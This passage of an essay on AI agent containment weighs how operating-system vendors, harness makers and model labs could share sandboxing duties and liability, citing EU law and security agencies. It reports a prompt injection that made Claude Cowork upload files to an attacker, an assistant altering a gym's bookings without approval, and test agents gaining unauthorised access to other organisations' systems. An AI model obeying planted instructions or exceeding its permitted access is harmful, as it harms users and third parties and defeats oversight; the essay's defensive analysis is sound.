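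The argument also applies to cloud machines that run agents. Microsoft's cloud PCs for agents keep the agent off the user's computer, so a compromise damages only a PC that the company can throw away. InfoQ reports that another Microsoft service runs each agent's code in a micro-VM and blocks outgoing connections unless a policy allows them. With Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's engineers moved control out of the model and into the software that runs it after finding that standing credentials, which an agent holds all the time, increased the risk.

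These are good designs, and they support the principle that an agent shouldn't police itself, but they don't support giving the decision to the vendor of the user's operating system. In these cases, the company that operates the server enforces the limits. The difference is easy to miss when Microsoft is both the vendor and the server operator, but Apple's rules don't protect a developer with a Mac who rents an agent on Google's servers.

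### Recognising an agent

To apply a default to agents, the operating system must identify which programs are agents, and this is difficult. A harness may be a short script run by Python or Node, which also run many ordinary programs. The only behaviour that distinguishes it from those programs may be that it contacts a model, which chat programs also do.

Microsoft's current methods depend largely on Microsoft already knowing about an agent. Agent 365 began by detecting OpenClaw on Windows computers, with GitHub Copilot CLI and Claude Code to follow. Microsoft's 2025 principles also require agents that integrate with Windows to carry a digital signature from a trusted source, so that Windows can block any that misbehave. A newly written agent would not be on any list and might not have a signature.

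Guessing from behaviour which programs are agents would miss some agents and restrict some ordinary programs. Suppose a company has 10,000 computers, each with two agents and 300 other programs, and a detector recognises 95% of agents and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. It would miss 1,000 of the 20,000 agents. It would also restrict 3,000 of the three million other programs, breaking three programs for every agent it missed. The rates are invented, but ordinary programs will always greatly outnumber agents, so even a very accurate detector would break a lot of software.

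Separate agent accounts reduce the problem. Once an agent starts under its own account, Windows can treat everything that account does as the agent's work, including running a script the model has just written, without having to recognise the script. Somebody still has to start the agent under that account, so this works only for agents whose makers or owners cooperate.

The better reply is to limit every program that the user has no particular reason to trust, without trying to recognise agents. macOS already does a little of this. Since 2019, it has asked the user before a program, agent or not, first opens the Documents or Desktop folder. But it treats commands run in a terminal window as the terminal's own, so a developer who has let the terminal read Documents has given the same access to every agent that runs there.

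A stricter version would deny all new programs access to things that few of them need, such as the browser's saved passwords or the keys a developer uses to log in to servers. An operating-system vendor could set those limits without knowing what job an agent had been given, and they would cover the weekend agent as well as Claude Code. They would also break some legitimate software, such as backup programs and password managers, unless each program got an exception. Vista's designers limited this kind of breakage by applying stricter rules to new programs than to old ones. That would work less well for developers, who write new scripts every day.

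## Dividing the responsibility and the liability

An operating-system vendor could stop every new program from reading the browser's saved passwords, but somebody would still have to decide which password manager gets an exception. The arguments for model labs and harness makers ran into similar limits, so perhaps no single company should do the whole job. It could be split like this:

- The operating-system vendor supplies limits that an agent can't get around, and repairs them when they fail.
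- The harness maker turns those limits on and fits them to the task.
- The model lab makes its models less likely to attempt something harmful.
- The computer's owner, or an employer's administrator, controls exceptions.

On the website job, Windows would be able to refuse a change to the server configuration, and the harness would request that limit before running the first command. The model would rarely propose the change anyway, and only the developer could lift the limit. Under this division, the harness maker still chooses the containment default but depends on the operating-system vendor to provide useful limits.

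### Who holds this position

Anthropic comes closest. Its engineers advise containing the agent's environment first and steering the model second. Where the typical user can't judge an exception, they want administrators to set a boundary that is always on. Anthropic already trains models and makes harnesses, so this division leaves it with both jobs. When it moved locally installed tools out of Cowork's virtual machine, it left customers' administrators to decide which ones to allow. That may be the right choice, but it spares Anthropic the work of containing those tools.

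Microsoft's arrangement for Windows has most of the same parts. It also suits Microsoft's business, because Microsoft sells Intune, the service employers would use to require the limits.

Docker's *Below the Harness* (2026) agrees that enforcement belongs beneath the harness, but proposes that each organisation write one policy for all its agents and keep one record of what they do. According to Docker, the major coding agents have each changed their default sandbox and approval behaviour several times in the past year, so a company that uses ten harnesses has ten sets of limits that keep changing. This is a real problem, but Docker sells this kind of layer, and a product marketing manager wrote the article. Home users also have nobody to write such a policy for them.

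The source with the least commercial interest is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The agencies divide their advice among the developers, vendors and operators of agents, and recommend overlapping controls so that security doesn't depend on any single one. They give operating-system vendors no separate role, so they support dividing the work but don't endorse this particular division.

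Each company favours an arrangement that lets it keep the part it sells. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence for the arrangement than agreement among people with no product at stake would be, though this doesn't make the arrangement wrong.

### When each company relies on the others

The main objection to dividing responsibility is that each party may neglect its part because it relies on the others. A lab may tolerate a weakness in its model because harnesses have sandboxes. A harness maker may leave its sandbox off because the model resists most attacks, and an operating-system vendor may wait for harness makers to request containment. IBM's researchers encountered a version of this problem when the maker of a commercial agent argued that its users had consented to whatever the agent did.

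Suppose three companies each supply one layer, and each layer independently stops 90% of harmful actions. Out of 1,000 attempts, one gets through all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If each company relaxes because it is counting on the others, and its layer stops only 70%, then 27 get through. That is far more than one, but fewer than the 100 that would get past one careful company working alone. Three fairly careless companies can therefore do better than one careful company, as long as their layers fail independently.

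Layers of defense often fail together. When a hidden instruction made Claude Cowork upload files to an attacker's Anthropic account, the model followed the instruction and the sandbox allowed the destination. If 20 of 1,000 attack attempts use a route that every layer permits, at least 20 will succeed, however well the layers stop the rest.

A partial remedy is to test each layer with the others switched off, so that no company can improve its own result by relying on another's work. A lab would publish attack success rates measured without harness safeguards, as Anthropic already does for some tests. A harness maker would test its sandbox with a model that always obeys the attacker. An operating-system vendor would test its limits against a harness that the attacker controls.

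One company should also be accountable for whether the limits are on when somebody first uses the agent. The harness maker is the obvious choice, because its software is part of every installation and can check whether the sandbox started. If the operating system can't supply a suitable limit, the harness can at least refuse to run the command.

### Responsibility for a gym booking

In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report that an AI assistant had made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval and couldn't undo the removal.

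An action like this can pass all three layers without any of them malfunctioning. The model finds a way to complete the task, the harness allows it because the user asked the agent to book a class, and the operating system allows a connection to the gym's website. Responsibility then depends on what each party knew and could have prevented. The findings below are hypothetical, and several could be true at once.

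| What the records might show | Who is mainly responsible | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the agent to get a place at anyone's expense | The user | The full request |
| The lab knew that the model often took such shortcuts and didn't warn harness makers | The model lab | The model version, the lab's test results and the conversation |
| The harness made an irreversible change without asking | The harness maker | The tool calls, the settings in force and any permission prompts |
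| An administrator had switched that prompt off | The administrator | A history of who changed which setting |
| The harness had blocked the site, but the connection went through | The operating-system vendor | The policy and the system's network log |
| The booking system let one customer remove another | The gym or its software supplier | The server's log |

The operating-system vendor would probably not be responsible for the gym booking. A layer fails only if it lets through something it was supposed to stop, and nobody had set the vendor's software to block the site.

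Different companies hold these records, which makes them hard to combine. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe several agents that together wrongly approve a payment, with logs too fragmented for anyone to tell which part caused the error. It would help if the harness gave each job a number that the harness, the operating system and the online service all recorded beside every action. The agencies recommend denying agents write access to their logs and having a person review any request to delete logs.

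A list of the agent's actions isn't enough for investigators. Anthropic points out that when hidden instructions have steered an agent into stealing data, the log contains only a successful, authorised request. Investigators also need to see what the agent read beforehand, which may include private emails or a customer's code. One compromise would be to keep this material on the customer's own system for, say, 90 days and let the companies see it only in a dispute.

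The records must also distinguish the agent from its user. NIST, the American standards agency, warns in *Back to the Future* that an agent running under a person's account can impersonate that person. It recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials, tied to whoever operates it. The gym's log would then show that the customer's agent had changed the waiting list, but only if the gym's website accepted such identities. NIST concedes that separate identities are harder to arrange with consumers, who often give the agent their password.

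### The least-cost avoider

Assigning responsibility settles who is to blame for an incident and gives somebody a reason to prevent the next one. Under the least-cost-avoider principle from law and economics, the study of how legal rules affect incentives, liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. That party will then take a precaution whenever the precaution costs less than the losses it prevents. Choosing the party requires counting the harm that would remain as well as the cost of prevention, because a precaution that costs almost nothing may also prevent almost nothing.

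A hypothetical coding agent has a million users. Each year, 1,000 of them lose files worth $5,000 per person, so the expected annual loss is $5 million. The operating-system vendor, the harness maker and the model lab could each take one precaution.

| Who acts | Yearly cost of prevention | Losses prevented | Expected losses left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | 0% | $5 million | $5 million |
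| Operating-system vendor | $3 million | 80% | $1 million | $4 million |
| Harness maker | $1 million | 70% | $1.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Model lab | $2 million | 50% | $2.5 million | $4.5 million |

The harness maker is the least-cost avoider here, even though the vendor's precaution would prevent more harm. If the harness maker is liable for the losses, it can cut its yearly cost from $5 million to $2.5 million by turning on its sandbox. If the vendor is liable instead, it will take its own precaution, but the total cost will be $4 million. The vendor could spend less by paying the harness maker to turn on the sandbox, though such deals become difficult when there are hundreds of harnesses.

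Leaving losses with users would probably prevent few of them. The average user loses only $5 a year, which doesn't justify even an hour setting up a sandbox.

The example also counts against making every layer as strong as possible. Once the harness maker has acted, the lab would have to spend $2 million to prevent half of the remaining $1.5 million in losses, which isn't worth it. The spending would be worthwhile if the losses were much larger.

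If the same million people use five harnesses instead of one, each maker has to spend $1 million on its own sandbox. The makers' precautions then cost $5 million and leave $1.5 million in losses, a total of $6.5 million, which is worse than doing nothing. The vendor's single precaution still brings the total to $4 million if all five harnesses run on its system, so the vendor becomes the least-cost avoider, as it would with as few as three harnesses.

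The cheapest option may also be a combination. Suppose the vendor builds a shared sandbox for $1 million, and each of the five harness makers spends $200,000 fitting it to its own product. If this still prevents 70% of the losses, the total, including the remaining losses, is $3.5 million. The economic case for dividing the job depends on a sandbox being much cheaper to fit than to build. OpenAI's trouble with Codex on Windows suggests that it often is.

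A court or legislator would have to get the real costs of precautions from the companies, which have an interest in overstating their own. The principle also works badly when the cheapest avoider can't pay. A volunteer project might be able to prevent a loss by changing one setting, but the threat of a $5 million claim gives it little incentive to do so if it has no money.

### The EU's secure-by-default rule

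The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) comes closest to a legal rule about containment defaults. It requires software to reach the EU market with a "secure by default configuration", unless a manufacturer and a business customer agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. The main rules apply from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then must comply only if they are substantially modified afterwards.

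The act requires manufacturers to limit the ways an attacker could reach the product, reduce the impact of incidents, and record relevant internal activity unless the user opts out. Manufacturers apply these requirements where applicable, based on their own risk assessment, and the act doesn't require a sandbox. A harness maker could argue that permission prompts are enough. A regulator could reply that people approve 93% of prompts, and the act's wording doesn't settle which of them would be right.

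The act covers harness makers and operating-system vendors as manufacturers, and model labs less directly. A manufacturer's duties extend to remote processing that its product needs, if the manufacturer designed the software for that processing or had it designed. Under that wording, Anthropic's servers would probably count as part of Claude Code, but not as part of another company's harness that connects to Claude.

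Open-source agents may fall outside the act altogether. It generally excludes free and open-source software that its makers don't monetise, and non-profit projects that put all their earnings after costs towards non-profit aims. Organisations that support open-source projects intended for commercial use have lighter duties, and regulators can't fine them. OpenClaw, which is run by a non-profit foundation and ships with its sandbox off, might therefore avoid the secure-by-default rule, although a company that sold a product built on it could not.

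The act allows any organisation to set stricter requirements for the software it buys, so buyers don't have to wait for regulators. A government department or a large employer could refuse any agent whose sandbox isn't on by default.

### Compensation for defective software

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), requires member states to let people claim compensation for damage caused by defective products. It defines products to include software and applies to those placed on the market after 8 December 2026.

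Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage: death or injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. Somebody could claim if an agent wiped their family photographs, but a company normally couldn't if an agent took down its website. Data theft isn't covered either, so a stolen password wouldn't be enough by itself. Other national laws may still help in these cases.

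The directive doesn't require containment either. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court must consider how people could foreseeably use it and what other products they would use with it. A product isn't defective just because a better one exists, so a claimant couldn't win only by pointing to a competitor's stricter sandbox. But if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, a court must presume a defect unless the company can rebut the presumption. Once the Cyber Resilience Act applies, an insecure default could therefore make a claim easier to win.

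All three kinds of company could be liable, on different grounds:

- A harness maker is liable for its own product, including defective components that it chose to integrate.
- A model lab may be liable for such a component, because the directive's definition includes digital services that a product can't work without.
- An operating-system vendor is liable for defects in the operating system, though a claimant might struggle to show that the lack of a default for agents is one.

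If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and that company can then seek contributions from the others under national law. This partly answers the worry about companies blaming each other, because they have to settle their shares among themselves. Companies can't use their terms of service to exclude liability. An attacker's involvement doesn't reduce what a company owes, although the injured person's own fault can.

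The rules on evidence may affect what companies choose to record. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company fails to do so. But a company can't disclose a log it never kept, which could tempt some to keep fewer logs. The directive partly guards against this by requiring the court to presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can rebut either presumption.

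The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The maker with the loosest default may therefore face the least legal risk under both laws.

### Official guidance on agents

The Australian-led guidance is more explicit about containment, but it is voluntary. CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced its release on 1 May. The agencies tell developers and vendors to build in "fail-safe defaults and containment mechanisms", and they want agents to stop and consult a person when a situation is uncertain. They tell vendors and operators to isolate agents where possible. They also say that a system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval.

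Their most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive work. An organisation that followed this literally might not use an agent for the website job, because the agent would have to read a live server's configuration.

NIST's work is at an earlier stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project on 5 February to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. But NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, its page about the work, still called this a potential project in November and invited comments. (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's term for AI.)

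NIST's work is mainly for organisations that adopt agents, and it places no duty on labs, harness makers or operating-system vendors. It concerns identity more than containment. NIST says that agents on a user's computer need a hardened harness, but only that they "might" also run in a sandbox.

### The European Commission's inquiries

The European Commission has been asking OpenAI and Anthropic about containment under a different law, the AI Act, which requires companies that build the most capable models to assess and reduce the risk of harm from them. During tests in the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the Commission documents, but its AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, as Constantin (2026) reports in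 *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The requests cover outside evaluation, monitoring of how models are used, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

By 6 December, the Commission had not opened formal investigations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's sources expected them that month or in January, but a spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

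Both sets of incidents happened during testing, not in products customers were using. The AI Act exempts research, so some lawyers doubt that it covers them. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission argues this and wins, labs will have a strong legal reason to contain models properly during testing. Harness makers would still be free to ship the same models with the sandbox off, at least until the Cyber Resilience Act applies a year later.
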